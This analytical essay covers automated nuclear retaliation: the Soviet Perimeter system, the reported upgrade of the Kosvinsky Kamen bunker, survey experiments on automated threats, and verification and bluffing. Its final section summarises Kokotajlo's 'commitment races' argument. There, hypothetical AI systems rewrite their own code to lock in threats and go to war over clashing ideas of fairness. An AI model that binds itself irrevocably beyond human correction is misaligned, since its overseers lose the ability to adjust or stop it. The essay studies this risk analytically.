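The accounts differ over what happens in the command post between the loss of contact and the launch of the command missiles. In Blair's 1993 article, electronic devices detect the break in communications and the nearby explosions, and the apparatus composes and transmits the launch order. A small team has to carry out "certain mechanical procedures", but he describes the rest as "totally automated".

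According to Khodorkovsky, Yarynich later clarified that the final decision belonged to people in a protected command post. He had visited these posts in the early 1980s. They were spherical concrete bunkers deep underground, where a handful of duty officers might have to decide whether to retaliate.

Blair's small team and Yarynich's duty officers may well be the same people doing the same things, but Blair and Yarynich disagree about whether they were free to refuse. Yarynich is the better witness on this point because he had worked on the system and was Blair's own source. But he could only report what the procedures allowed. We can't know whether officers who had lost contact with Moscow and felt the ground shake would have used their discretion, because none were ever in that position.

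Podvig objects to how the press and other experts use the name Perimeter. In replies to readers of a 2006 post on his website, Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces, he wrote that Perimeter was "just a communication system" with no automatic response. Podvig (2026), in *Is the Dead Hand back?*, describes the Dead Hand as a general approach to nuclear command, in which the leadership authorises retaliation in advance and reserve command posts carry it out. Perimeter is only one of many channels that could deliver the command posts' order. In this narrower sense, Perimeter makes no decisions, because the rules about when to retaliate belong to the wider command system. His dispute with Blair is therefore partly about terminology, since both describe a system in which officers or equipment outside the leadership could order a launch after the leaders were dead.

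The designers considered a fully automatic version. According to Podvig's chapter, the original plan was for the leader to activate Perimeter at the first signs of an attack. If the command station then received no order to stop within a set time, it would launch the command missiles by itself. The leader could call off the launch if the warning turned out to be false, but if an attack killed the leader first, the launch would go ahead. The Soviets rejected this plan because the stop order might fail. In the version they seem to have deployed, a person has to give the order to launch.

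The rejected plan would have started a nuclear war if a living leader's stop order had failed to get through. Under the adopted plan, silence from the leadership merely allows officers to consider retaliation, and only if the sensors have also recorded nuclear explosions. Kahn had rejected his imaginary machine because nobody could control it once deterrence failed, and the Soviets rejected a real design on similar grounds.

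### Belyakov's proposal

The best documentary evidence that the Soviet system was not fully automatic is a 1985 internal Communist Party paper by Oleg Belyakov, who headed the Central Committee's department for military industry. Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces published translated extracts. Among other complaints about the strategic forces, Belyakov wrote that a proposal for "a fully automated retaliatory strike system" was not getting enough attention. Under the proposal, the top leadership would activate the system in a crisis, "with a notification to the adversary".

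Perimeter had gone on duty at the start of that year. If it had already worked in automatic mode, Belyakov would have had no reason to complain, and a man in his position would presumably have known. He was also writing for colleagues and had no foreign audience to impress. The document doesn't show what happened to the proposal or what the equipment could have done if someone had rewired it.

Belyakov's plan comes much closer than Perimeter to the doomsday-machine argument. It removes the last human decision and calls for telling the enemy so, and telling them would turn the system from a backup into a threat. Unlike Kahn's machine, it would run only when leaders switched it on because war seemed near. If false triggers were no more common in a crisis than at other times, running the machine for two weeks a year instead of all 52 would cut the yearly risk of a false trigger by 96%.

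Mistakes are probably more common in a crisis. Blair could not put a number on the risk of an accidental launch, but he thought it clearly rose in a nuclear crisis. Podvig's chapter adds that raising the readiness of nuclear forces can itself escalate a crisis, because the other side may read it as preparation for an attack. Announcing that a machine now controlled retaliation would be an extreme way of raising readiness. Belyakov's plan therefore confines the danger to the only weeks when the threat is much needed, but those are also the weeks when a mistake is most likely.

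### The bunker under Kosvinsky Kamen

In September 2026 three news organisations reported that Russia had revived the Dead Hand. The evidence came from Kosvinsky Kamen, a mountain in the Urals that contains a command post called Object 1335, or "Grot" (grotto). Soviet engineers had first proposed a command post of "absolute" protection in the second half of the 1970s. Surveys in 1981 found that radio waves passed unusually well through the mountain's rock, and construction began in 1982. In November 1983 Yarynich spent ten days in a waterlogged tunnel there while crews blasted around him, and managed to get a radio signal out through the rock.

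*Military documents reveal how Russia has reactivated a top-secret doomsday system*, by the Danish investigative outlet Danwatch (2026), describes the recent building work. Danwatch's reporters worked with The Sunday Times and the Dossier Center, a Russian investigative group, to collect more than two million procurement documents from a public Russian database. When the authorities tried to restrict access, the reporters kept downloading with automated scripts and servers in Russia, Kazakhstan and Belarus. From 2018 to 2024, the Russian military ordered enough steel for three Eiffel Towers and more than 600 kilometres of electric cable for the site. *Times report says Russia reactivated its “Dead Hand” nuclear retaliation system* (The Insider, 2026) adds that the complex has at least 24 underground chambers and that its main and emergency exits are about 2.5 kilometres apart.

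These documents are good evidence that Russia enlarged and re-equipped the bunker, but orders for steel and cable don't show who or what can launch the missiles. For that, the investigators relied on articles by Russian officers. Viktor Khalin, a retired major general, had helped develop Perimeter and returned in the mid-2000s to lead work on a new control component. In 2022 he wrote that work was under way at Object 1335 to put Perimeter's automation system on experimental duty. A Colonel Andreyev wrote in 2025 that the facility had gone on full combat duty in 2023.

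Khalin also wrote in a newspaper for missile veterans that Russia's leaders now had almost perfectly reliable means of retaliating in both automated mode, with an officer in the bunker taking the final step, and automatic mode, without one. In 2026 he repeated that the facility was technically capable of an automatic retaliatory strike.

Khalin helped build the system and should know what it does, but he was a retired general praising his own project to fellow veterans, so he may not have been critical enough about its reliability. His claim is also narrower than some of the headlines. He says the system can do this if the leadership selects that mode, and there is no public evidence that the leadership ever has.

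Podvig denied that the system had been revived, since "you cannot reactivate the Dead Hand" if nobody ever deactivated it. He published a translated chronology of the unit that runs the bunker, taken from a poster the Dossier Center had found, and argued that it left no doubt the facility had been operating for some time. Blair's article supports him on the wider system, as Blair wrote in 1993 that the Russians were spending lavishly to keep the Dead Hand on constant alert. The journalists seem to be right that a large upgrade took place, but Podvig is right that this doesn't amount to a revival.

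He is less consistent about automatic mode. In 2006 he wrote that the Soviet Union never built an automatic doomsday machine. In 2026 he wrote that Khalin's automatic mode was not entirely new, because the capability had existed in the 1980s. The two statements can both be true if the Soviet equipment could in principle have run without an operator but the Soviets never deployed it that way. That reading also fits Belyakov's complaint. It leaves open how much work it would have taken to switch modes, and so how much of what Khalin describes is new.

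### Whether the officer in the bunker matters

Podvig also doubts that the two modes differ much in a reserve command post. In one, an officer deep in a mountain sees a red light and turns a key. In the automatic mode, the signal that lights the lamp goes directly to the launch circuit. Podvig questions whether this difference matters if the officer's orders are to turn the key whenever the light comes on.

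The officer's presence matters to the extent that he might refuse to launch. Soviet officers had some record of refusing. Most of those who once received a mistaken preliminary command recognised the error and did not act on it. Suppose an officer would refuse half of all mistaken launches and a tenth of justified ones. Putting him in the bunker would halve the risk from false triggers and still leave a 90% chance of retaliation after a real attack, which by the earlier arithmetic is far more than deterrence requires. He would be most valuable if a single warhead hit Moscow. Both conditions might then be met, and only someone who wondered why no other explosions had followed could stop the launch.

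Podvig thinks automation is more worrying at an earlier stage, when staff assess early-warning data. In the Soviet and Russian system, unlike the American one, this stage also includes the leadership's preliminary command. Computers already do much of the work at this stage, and people who follow their output without question may add little even though they are formally in control.

How dangerous this is depends on what a warning can trigger. If Russian forces cannot launch until nuclear explosions have occurred on Russian soil, a false warning can at worst produce a mistaken preliminary command, which removes an important safeguard but does not start a war. In a country prepared to launch on warning alone, the same error could lead directly to an attack. Podvig's point therefore applies most strongly to states that do not wait for explosions, and the case for Perimeter as a safety device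 depends on the claim that the Soviet Union did wait.

### What a secret system was for

The Soviet government never announced Perimeter. A government that wanted to use it as a threat would have had strong reason to reveal it, as Belyakov proposed to do with his own machine, and Yarynich later told Hoffman that keeping such a deterrent secret was "utter stupidity". Some American officials evidently knew a good deal about Perimeter by 1993, when they confirmed parts of Blair's account.

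Secrecy has a military advantage because an enemy cannot aim at a command post it doesn't know about. A secret backup could also contribute to deterrence indirectly, since even without knowing about command missiles, American planners could suspect that some Soviet forces would survive and respond. But they could not take Perimeter itself into account when judging whether killing the Soviet leadership would prevent retaliation.

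A second possible purpose was to make Soviet leaders less likely to launch on a false warning. A leader who thinks an attack will destroy his ability to retaliate has a strong reason to launch as soon as he receives a warning, even a doubtful one. If he trusts that his forces will retaliate whatever happens to him, he can wait to see whether the warning is genuine. Unlike a threat, this benefit doesn't depend on the enemy knowing about the system, so it fits a secret system much better.

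Support for this view comes from Gennady Khromov, who had worked with the Soviet Military Industrial Commission since the 1960s and took part in many decisions about strategic weapons. He wrote notes in a copy of Podvig's book, and Podvig published two of them in 2019 on Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces. Khromov distinguished three kinds of response by their timing:

- A launch on warning takes place before any enemy warhead has landed.
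- A launch under attack takes place after the first warheads have exploded but while others are still on their way.
- Retaliation after ride-out takes place after the country has absorbed the attack.

Podvig's chapter had described launch on warning as the main Soviet option, but Khromov told him that the Soviet Union never relied on it. According to Khromov, even a launch under attack required nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, and the preferred option was to retaliate after riding out the attack, partly because this gave the leaders more time to decide. Podvig accepted the correction. His reasons for trusting Khromov are fairly good, since he had found nothing in a separate collection of Soviet documents that contradicted what Khromov told him.

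Geography helps to explain the policy. The Soviet Union could not count on detecting an attack with two different types of sensor early enough to act on it, so the system's designers could not assume that leaders would reach a decision before the first warheads landed. The preliminary command gave leaders a step short of war that they could take in those minutes. Podvig argues that this relieved much of the pressure on them, because they could wait for explosions to confirm the attack before doing anything irreversible. He adds that the system could probably have handled the accidental launch of a few missiles without retaliating.

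The argument can be put in numbers. Suppose a leader thinks a warning is genuine with probability *q*, and that if he waits, his forces will still be able to retaliate with probability *s*. Launching on a false warning costs him *L*. Failing to retaliate against a real attack costs him *V*. If he launches at once, his missiles always get away. He then does better to launch immediately only if

*qV*(1 − *s*) > (1 − *q*)*L*.

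If the two losses are equal, the confidence he needs before launching at once is 1/(2 − *s*):

| Chance that retaliation survives if he waits | Confidence needed to launch at once |
|---|---|
| 0% | 50% |
| 50% | 67% |
| 90% | 91% |
| 99% | 99% |

A leader without a backup would launch if he thought the warning was more likely real than false. With a highly reliable backup, he would launch only when almost certain. The effect is smaller for a more cautious leader. A leader who thinks starting a war by mistake would be ten times worse than failing to retaliate needs 91% confidence in the warning to launch even with no backup, and 99% with a backup that works nine times in ten.

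This reasoning assumes that a leader badly wants to retaliate, while the doomsday-machine argument assumes that he would hold back once an attack had happened. The same leader might be frightened into launching during the warning but see no point in retaliating afterwards. But a leader who puts no value on retaliation (*V* = 0) has no reason to launch on a doubtful warning, so he does not need Perimeter to hold him back.

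The restraint argument also supports only some parts of the system. A leader can wait if *s* is high, and hardened bunkers, backup radio channels and officers with authority to act can make it high. Removing the officers might raise *s* a little further, but it would also remove the last check on a false trigger. The argument therefore supports building Perimeter as Yarynich described it, but gives little reason to build Belyakov's machine. The United States pursued a similar goal with less technology, by giving military commanders advance authority to retaliate if they lost contact with national leaders and saw signs of nuclear explosions.

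Perimeter may have made it safer to wait, but the Soviet Union had already decided to rely on retaliation after ride-out. Podvig places that decision in the late 1960s and early 1970s, more than a decade before Perimeter went on duty. The 1983 false alarm associated with the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov also came before Perimeter, which is another reason not to give the system too much credit. In the early 1980s the Soviet Union was also spending heavily on the ability to respond faster. Engineers hardened a new version of the SS-18 so that it could take off through the effects of nuclear explosions, and Khromov said the programme cost as much as the hardened silos of the previous decade. These missiles were still supposed to be launched only after the first explosions, but using them this way left leaders less time than retaliation after ride-out.

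No Soviet leader is known to have held back because he trusted Perimeter. Restraint is a plausible benefit of the system and fits its secrecy, but the secrecy also fits the simpler explanation that the Soviet military wanted to be able to fight back after losing Moscow. Yarynich did not think the problem of hasty launches was solved. He later argued for taking missiles off alert because he feared that keeping them ready to fire within minutes could lead to a mistaken launch. He also wanted Russia and the United States to share the secrets of their command systems, which he believed would let each deter the other with far fewer warheads, but neither government was interested.

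It is unclear whether Russia still waits for nuclear explosions before retaliating. Podvig noted in 2019 that a scenario President Putin had described in an interview sounded like launch on warning. He was inclined to discount it because, even with better radars and satellites, geography still left too little warning time for a considered decision. If he is wrong, Russian leaders have given up the delay that made Perimeter look like a safeguard, and a false warning could now lead to a launch before anyone in the bunker had to decide anything.

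## Whether opponents believe an automated threat

The doomsday-machine argument applies only if the enemy knows about the machine. Perimeter was secret, so we can't learn from its history how an opponent reacts to an automated threat, and no government has openly switched on such a machine in a crisis. The best evidence comes from surveys. For *Delegating Destruction* (2026), Schwartz and Horowitz registered their hypotheses in advance, then described an imaginary crisis to two samples of the British public and a group of Members of Parliament (MPs).

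### A Russian invasion of Estonia

In the scenario it is 2030, and Russia has invaded Estonia, a NATO member. The war in Ukraine formally ended in 2025, Vladimir Putin still leads Russia, and his nuclear stockpile is still large. Britain has to decide whether to join other NATO countries in attacking the invaders with missiles or strike aircraft. Putin's warning against doing so came in three versions:

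- In the ambiguous version, he warns NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against his forces. He does not mention nuclear weapons.
- In the human-controlled version, he threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries at the first sign of such an attack. British and American intelligence agencies confirm that he has given the order.
- In the automated version, he makes the same nuclear threat but announces that artificial intelligence will carry it out as soon as Russian early-warning systems detect NATO missiles or strike aircraft. The intelligence agencies confirm the order and add that the system is on.

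Respondents then estimated how likely Russia was to use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line, and how likely it was to use one by mistake if NATO did not. They also rated how much they would support Britain crossing the line, on a seven-point scale.

In this scenario, Putin uses an automated nuclear threat to keep territory that Russia has just seized. This differs from threatening to retaliate for a nuclear attack on Russia, because NATO has promised to defend the seized territory, and the two commitments are incompatible. Political scientists such as Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann argue that nuclear threats made for offensive purposes fail because nobody believes them. The experiments tested whether automating such a threat could make it believable.

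### What the public and MPs answered

In the first study, all respondents first read the ambiguous warning, then half read the human-controlled threat and half read the automated one. Mentioning nuclear weapons made a large difference by itself. In their 2025 preprint, Schwartz and Horowitz report that 35% of respondents thought nuclear use more likely than not after the ambiguous warning, and 56% did after an explicit threat, while support for crossing the line fell from 54% to 45%.

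The table shows what automation added to the explicit threat.

| | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 800 citizens | About 1,060 citizens | 117 MPs |
| Date | September 2023 | February 2024 | October 2024 |
| Perceived chance of nuclear use if NATO crosses the line | 12.3 points higher | Higher | No significant change (39.1% against 38.5%) |
| Perceived chance of accidental use | Over 13 points higher | Higher | No significant change (28.2% against 26.3%) |
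| Willingness to back down | Higher | No significant change | Higher (support for crossing the line about 9 points lower) |

In Study 1, 20% of respondents who read the automated threat strongly opposed crossing the line, compared with 10.9% of those who read the human-controlled one. But between 42% and 47% supported crossing it. Automation did not make respondents significantly more afraid of Russia in general, more willing to raise military spending or more attached to Britain's nuclear weapons, perhaps because any explicit nuclear threat was enough to push those attitudes close to their limits.

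Study 2 used weaker wording. The first survey had told readers of the automated version that a computer, rather than Putin, would make the final decision. Schwartz and Horowitz removed that sentence because a real system might well have an override, and they removed the matching sentence about Putin from the human-controlled version. The automated threat was still more credible, but its effect on willingness to back down was no longer statistically significant. That effect still pointed in the expected direction, so the result is too imprecise to show that the possible override made the difference.

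MPs read all three versions, worded as in Study 2, with the two nuclear ones in random order. They thought the automated threat no more credible than the human-controlled one, but they were less willing to defy it. The nine-point fall amounts to ten or eleven MPs. On the full seven-point scale, the human-controlled threat moved the average by 0.39 from the ambiguous warning, and automation moved it by only a further 0.18.

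### Why MPs would yield to a threat they found no more credible

Schwartz and Horowitz offer two explanations. One is that MPs were less sure of their estimates when a computer was in charge, because the technology was new and nobody can bargain with it. An MP who is certain the chance of nuclear use is 39% and one who thinks it could equally well be 9% or 69% have the same average estimate, but the second may worry more about the worst case. This explanation works only if MPs dislike uncertainty for its own sake, since someone who simply weighs each outcome by its probability would treat the two cases alike. Schwartz and Horowitz compare it to Pascal's Wager, the argument that it is prudent to believe in God because the possible loss from not believing is infinite. The comparison goes too far, because if nuclear war counted as an infinite loss, a 38.5% chance of it under Putin's personal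 control would already have persuaded every MP to back down.

The other explanation is that MPs thought a retreat would be easier to defend to voters if they could point to an unprecedented machine. This could be true even if MPs did not fear the machine more than Putin, as long as the public did, and in both public surveys it did. If this explanation is right, an automated threat can give the other side's politicians an excuse to yield even when they privately doubt the threat. The survey of MPs did not ask about either motive, and with only 117 respondents, the result could also be due to chance.

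A threat should work by making it more dangerous to cross a line than to respect it. In Study 1, however, automation raised the perceived chance of nuclear use by 12.3 points if NATO crossed the line and by over 13 points if it did not, so crossing the line added no more danger than it did under human control. Among MPs, crossing it added about 12 points under human control and 11 under automation. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that fear of an accident might itself encourage the target to back down. That could happen if backing down ended the crisis and Russia then switched the machine off, but if NATO merely respects the line, the accident-prone machine keeps running.

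By the preprint's estimate, credibility accounted for just over a quarter of the link between automation and willingness to back down in the first study. The rest may come from dread of the machine, a wish to end the crisis quickly, or something the questions did not measure.

### What the surveys leave out

An individual's answer on a seven-point scale is weak evidence of what a cabinet would decide. Respondents spent a few minutes on a crisis that could not hurt them. A real prime minister would have intelligence briefings, allies to consult and private channels to Moscow, and could look for ways to confuse the Russian sensors before crossing the line. Public opinion still matters because politicians respond to it. Schwartz and Horowitz cite an experiment in which members of the Israeli parliament were more willing to use force when the public favoured it.

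A few weeks after the MPs answered the survey, Prime Minister Keir Starmer said that Russia's nuclear rhetoric would not deter British support for Ukraine. The preprint treats the survey as evidence against his claim, since MPs yielded somewhat to explicit threats. But Starmer was talking about a different war, and a leader has good reason to say he is undeterred whether or not it is true.

It is also unclear whether the scenario favored the automated threat or worked against it. The threat may have been weaker because NATO's treaty obliges Britain to help Estonia and because Russia has made nuclear threats over Ukraine that it did not carry out. But it may have been stronger because Russia once built a semi-automated system and has accepted enormous losses in Ukraine. The results might differ for a country with no treaty obligation, or for a standing threat that builds up over years instead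 of appearing in a crisis.

The survey's biggest omission is that it did not test whether people would believe the system was real and switched on, which is the first thing a government would want to know. Respondents were told that it was, because Schwartz and Horowitz wanted to compare the two threats in strong forms. They acknowledge that uncertainty about the machine could make the threat less effective.

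Even with that assurance, MPs put the chance of a nuclear launch at only 39%. If the machine was on, worked properly and had no override, NATO's attack would almost certainly have triggered it. MPs must have doubted something, whether the sensors, the intelligence agencies or the idea that nobody in Moscow would step in.

### Bluffs and hidden overrides

A state's claim to have automated retaliation may be false because the system doesn't exist, is switched off, or has an override that the state denies having. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) point out in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* that if automation gives a state more leverage, the state has an incentive to claim to have automated retaliation without accepting the danger.

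The hidden override is probably the most attractive of these. The Nautilus Institute's *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons* describes the underlying difficulty, which is that nuclear weapons should always work when leaders want them to and never otherwise. An automatic trigger makes a launch more certain when leaders want one, but also more likely when they don't. A secret override restores some of the safety. Under the assumptions used earlier, a machine was no longer worth having once its rate of false triggers exceeded 0.4% a year. If its owner can stop nine in ten false launches, the tolerable rate rises to 4%, provided that the enemy still believes nobody can stop the machine.

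But the enemy can do the same calculation and conclude that an override probably exists, which revives the doubt that automation was supposed to remove. Even with an override, the leader now has to act to prevent a launch rather than to order one. He may have only minutes, and his order may not get through. Soviet planners rejected one design for Perimeter because of this risk, though the same risk helps a state that wants to frighten its opponents.

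Opponents also have general reasons to be sceptical. Dan Reiter, a political scientist, argues that governments avoid tying their own hands because they want to be able to stay out of a war they would regret (*Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*, 2025). In a later chapter of the same book, *Leaders without Reason and Machines without Souls*, he concludes that no state, including the Soviet Union, has given a computer the power to start a war on its own. On this evidence, a government that announces full automation is claiming to have done something no state has done before. Leaders who pretended to be mad also did not gain credibility by it.

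Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, likewise expects armed forces to resist giving up control of their most destructive weapons. But the less confident a state is in its second-strike capability (its ability to retaliate after absorbing a nuclear attack), the more likely he thinks it is to take risks with automation. An opponent can use this to judge a state's claim that it has automated retaliation. The August 2026 article by Schwartz and Horowitz adds that a state losing a war may look desperate enough to automate, and that an autocrat known to distrust his officers may look more willing to trust a machine.

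Technical objections are less helpful to a sceptic. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that an AI system trusted with nuclear decisions would have to withstand enemies who feed it false data, and that there are no past nuclear wars on which to train it. These are good reasons for a government not to automate, but weaker reasons to think it couldn't, since a crude trigger like Kahn's imaginary computer, which only had to count explosions, needs no training data.

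### What inspectors could establish

Inspection works best on physical objects. The Soviet SS-20 and SS-25 missiles looked identical from the outside, but the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty banned only the SS-20. Inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons coming from their warheads. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) recounts this case and observes that no comparable test exists for AI systems. Researchers can examine the inner workings of a neural network, but not well enough to produce evidence that all experts would accept.

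Even the neutron detectors raised problems of trust. Under New START, a later treaty between the United States and Russia that has since expired, inspectors who brought their own equipment had to send it, or a copy, to the host country 30 days in advance. The host could partly dismantle the equipment during an eight-hour examination, and kept it in a building the host controlled between visits. According to *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems* (2024), inspectors mainly checked afterwards that the detectors responded to a known neutron source, and did little or nothing to find out whether someone had altered the software.

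A launch system would pose the same problem on a larger scale. Its owner could invite observers to watch simulated warning signals go in and a launch order come out. That would show that the machine can act without a person, but no number of demonstrations could show that nobody can stop it. An override might be a line of code that never runs during a test, a switch in another building, or a telephone number for the missile crews.

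Showing the code would help convince an opponent, but it would also reveal which sensors matter, how many detections trigger a launch and what might prevent one. The opponent might well use this knowledge. Schwartz and Horowitz cite war games by Jacquelyn Schneider, Benjamin Schechter and Rachael Shaffer, in which many players who had discovered a cyber weakness in the other side's nuclear command system chose to exploit it. In one scenario, between 11% and 21% of the groups with such an advantage launched a nuclear attack.

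Several research groups have proposed ways to confirm that a warhead is genuine without revealing its design. A similar method might one day confirm some property of a program without revealing the program. Inspectors would still need to know that the program they checked was the one connected to the missiles, and that the owner would not replace it after they left.

A country's claim that humans control its launch decisions is no easier to check than a claim that its retaliation is automated. When ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* discussed how to make sure countries keep their promises of human control, one speaker observed that each military closely guards how it uses AI. Schwartz and Horowitz concede that compliance with a ban on automated launch might be impossible to verify.

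### What announcements and spies could establish

An announcement puts a leader's reputation at risk. If he says that the machine is on and someone exposes the lie, other governments will doubt his next threat and his own public may punish him. Research that Schwartz and Horowitz cite finds that leaders face such consequences even in autocracies, though to a lesser extent. But a bluff may never be tested, because if the target backs down, nobody learns whether the machine was real.

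Outsiders can remain unsure for years whether an announced weapon exists. In 2018 Putin described an unmanned underwater vehicle, now called Poseidon, that would carry nuclear weapons. Horowitz reported in 2026 that experts still disagreed about whether it existed and how close it was to deployment.

A government can also be deliberately vague. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, suggest that a state facing a stronger conventional enemy might automate parts of its nuclear command to leave everyone uncertain about what would trigger a launch. A vague leader can bluff more easily because he never tells an outright lie, but he also puts less of his reputation at stake, which gives opponents less reason to believe him.

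In the summer of 2025, former Russian president Dmitry Medvedev and Donald Trump each sent a nuclear signal that the other side could not easily check. Medvedev alluded to the Dead Hand during an argument with Trump on social media. On 1 August, Trump replied that he had ordered two nuclear submarines into "the appropriate regions" in case Medvedev's words were "more than just that", as Axios reported in *Trump orders nuclear submarines closer to Russia "just in case"* (2025). The US Navy and the Pentagon would not say whether any submarine had moved, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Trump deploys two nuclear submarines* (2025). CSIS's *Trump Moves "Nuclear" Subs* judged the announcement too vague to give Russia much useful intelligence. The following Monday, the Kremlin called for restraint in nuclear rhetoric, as DW reported.

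Medvedev was no longer president and did not claim that anyone had switched the system on, so his threat was a poor match for the one in the surveys. Trump did not give way, but his "just in case" still shows how a government may act on a threat it only half believes. In *US nuclear signalling towards Russia*, Lavikainen (2025) called the American signal surprisingly strong and thought it useful for deterring further Russian threats.

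Espionage can establish facts that an announcement cannot. An engineer who worked on the system may know whether it has an override, and an intercepted message may show that the order to activate it was sent. But intelligence agencies may not understand what they observe. American intelligence tracked the 1984 test of Perimeter without recognising it, and Horowitz notes that accounts still disagree about whether the system was ever fully deployed.

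A state making an automated threat also wants the other side's spies to find evidence for it, so a document or conversation that seems to show the machine is real might have been planted. Evidence that the machine can be overridden is more trustworthy, because the owner would want to hide it. Good intelligence is therefore better at exposing a bluff than at proving that a leader has given up control.

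### Whether partial belief is enough

Schwartz and Horowitz argue that an opponent need not be certain that a threat is automated. In their journal article, they require only that the claim have a "non-zero probability" of being true, and in August 2026 they wrote that their survey results suggest partial belief might be enough. The surveys can't show this because they didn't measure reactions to an unconfirmed claim. Every respondent who read the automated threat also read that intelligence agencies had confirmed it.

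A calculation shows when partial belief should be enough to deter the target. Suppose that, compared with backing down, the target gains *G* by crossing the line if no launch follows and loses *L* if one does. As in Aambø's model, it should back down if the chance of a launch is above *G*/(*G* + *L*). Suppose also that a leader acting personally would launch 5% of the time, and a real machine 95% of the time. If the target believes in the machine with probability *b*, it puts the chance of a launch at 5% + 90% × *b*.

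| Loss from a launch, compared with the gain | Chance of launch needed to make the target back down | Belief in the machine needed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 times as large | 1% | None |
| 10 times as large | 9% | 5% |
| 3 times as large | 25% | 22% |
| Equal | 50% | 50% |

In the first row the machine is unnecessary, because the leader's own threat already works. A threat to answer a nuclear attack on the homeland usually belongs in the first or second row, so it can work even if the enemy strongly doubts the machine. Threats that protect a conquest are more likely to fall lower in the table, because the target may care a great deal about an ally and may expect only a limited strike, as in the Estonian scenario.

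The more governments bluff, the less reason an opponent has to believe an announcement. Suppose that one government in twenty would automate in such a crisis and announce it. If a tenth of the others would falsely announce the same thing, 34% of announcements would be true, which is enough for the first three rows. If half of the others would bluff, only 10% would be true, which is too low for the third row.

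The effect found in the public survey would also shrink. If people treat a bluff as an ordinary human-controlled threat, a claim they believe with 34% probability should raise the perceived chance of nuclear use by about 4 points instead of 12.3, and one they believe with 10% probability should raise it by little more than 1 point. Uncertainty might make up some of the difference if it frightens people by itself, as Schwartz and Horowitz suspect it did with the MPs. But many respondents in the first study supported crossing the line even when they were told that the machine was on, so a rumour of one is unlikely to change their minds.

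Schwartz and Horowitz call changes of 9 to 13 points meaningful but modest. They recommend that governments promise in advance to impose penalties, such as economic sanctions, on any state that their intelligence finds building an automated launch system. These penalties would fall more heavily on states that build such systems than on states that bluff. They would make later claims harder to believe and therefore less rewarding to make.

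In the 2025 preprint, Schwartz and Horowitz also make the riskier suggestion that a government expecting nuclear threats could declare beforehand that it will not give in to them, making it harder to back down. They did not test this, and they acknowledge that it could lead to escalation. Each side would then have made a commitment, and if Putin's machine were real, neither could easily yield.

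## The incentive to commit first and most rigidly

A government that declares it will ignore automated threats binds itself before any threat arrives. Its opponent has the same reason to switch on its retaliation system before hearing the declaration. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, argued that rushing to commit like this can be rational for each side and disastrous for both. His post on the Alignment Forum, a website about AI safety research, was mainly about future AI systems that could rewrite their own code. He described his claims as strong, vaguely stated and weakly held, though he later added that they had stood the test of time.

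### The argument for a commitment race

The argument runs in six steps.

1. Some agents choose only by the expected consequences of their options. They give no weight to how those options came about, for example through someone else's threat.
2. Such an agent will threaten anyone it expects to give in without retaliating.
3. It will also give in to a credible threat, unless it expects that surrender would invite enough further threats to make resistance worthwhile.
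4. If it learns of another agent's commitment before making its own, it therefore adapts to that commitment.
5. So each agent gains by binding itself before it learns how the other is bound, even if this leaves it less time to think.
6. Two agents that both do this may make commitments that collide.

Kokotajlo calls the agents in the first step consequentialists, in a narrower sense than is usual in ethics. A government that defies a blackmailer to discourage other blackmailers is a consequentialist in this sense, but one that defies him because it resents being blackmailed is not. Kokotajlo sums up the second and third steps by calling consequentialists bullies and cowards.

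The fifth step is that both sides would benefit from learning more about the world and each other before committing, but each wants to commit before the other does. Kokotajlo compares this to the centipede game, in which two players take turns choosing whether to pass a growing pot of money or take the larger part and end the game. Both do well if they pass many times, but each would like to stop just before the other.

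Kokotajlo argues that even intelligent agents may not foresee the collision and choose better commitments, because they have to choose early, when they may not yet be clever in the relevant ways. He imagines two AI systems that each resolve to punish bullies severely. One counts any demand beyond the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, the other counts any demand beyond the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, and when they meet years later they go to war.

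The example depends on a real conflict between two respectable ideas of fairness. The Nash solution is the deal that maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each side the same fraction of the most it could gain from any deal. Suppose one possible deal gives A 6 and B 10, and each extra unit for A beyond that reduces B's gain by 2.5, until A has 10 and B has nothing. The Nash solution gives A 6 and B 10, while the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each side about 7.1. If A is committed to the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution and B to the Nash solution, each will punish the other for asking for what it sincerely thinks is fair.

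Kokotajlo also considers the objection that threats and costly fights are fairly rare among people. He answers that an AI system could make a lifelong commitment by changing its code, whereas people cannot make such commitments at will, and that some AI systems may be harder to punish for making threats. He adds that people do fight and threaten each other, especially under anarchy. Relations between states are closer to anarchy than most relations between people are, and an automated retaliation system gives a state some of the ability an AI system has to commit itself through code.

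### Being first without moving first

Kokotajlo counts an agent as committing first if its commitment shapes the other's choice, whether or not it committed earlier in time. Each agent learns about the other gradually, and each choice it makes can take account only of the commitments it already knows about.

Suppose state A secretly activates a machine in 2030 to defend its claim to an island. State B activates its own in 2034, and both announce their machines in 2035. A committed four years earlier, but the two commitments are effectively simultaneous because neither government knew of the other's when it made its own. If B had instead predicted A's machine in 2029 and given up its claim, A would have won the race before building anything.

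Being predictable can therefore help an agent known to be stubborn but hurt one known to be adaptable, since an opponent can count on the adaptable agent to give in. A well-informed government that always chooses its best response to the situation can also lose to a poorly informed one that has already committed itself.

### A commitment stage before Chicken

The game of Chicken used earlier shows how much harm a race can do. Yielding to a firm opponent has a payoff of -1, winning has a payoff of 1, and a collision gives each side -10. A race can be modeled by adding a stage before the game in which each side secretly decides whether to bind itself to stand firm. Each side then learns what the other has done. Game theorists call this kind of two-stage contest a commitment game, which *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) credits to Renou (2009).

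A side that is still free will yield to one that has bound itself. If both are free, they play the mixed equilibrium, which is worth −0.1 to each. The choice in the first stage therefore looks like this:

| | Other stays free | Other binds itself |
|---|---|---|
| **Stay free** | −0.1, −0.1 | −1, +1 |
| **Bind yourself** | +1, −1 | −10, −10 |

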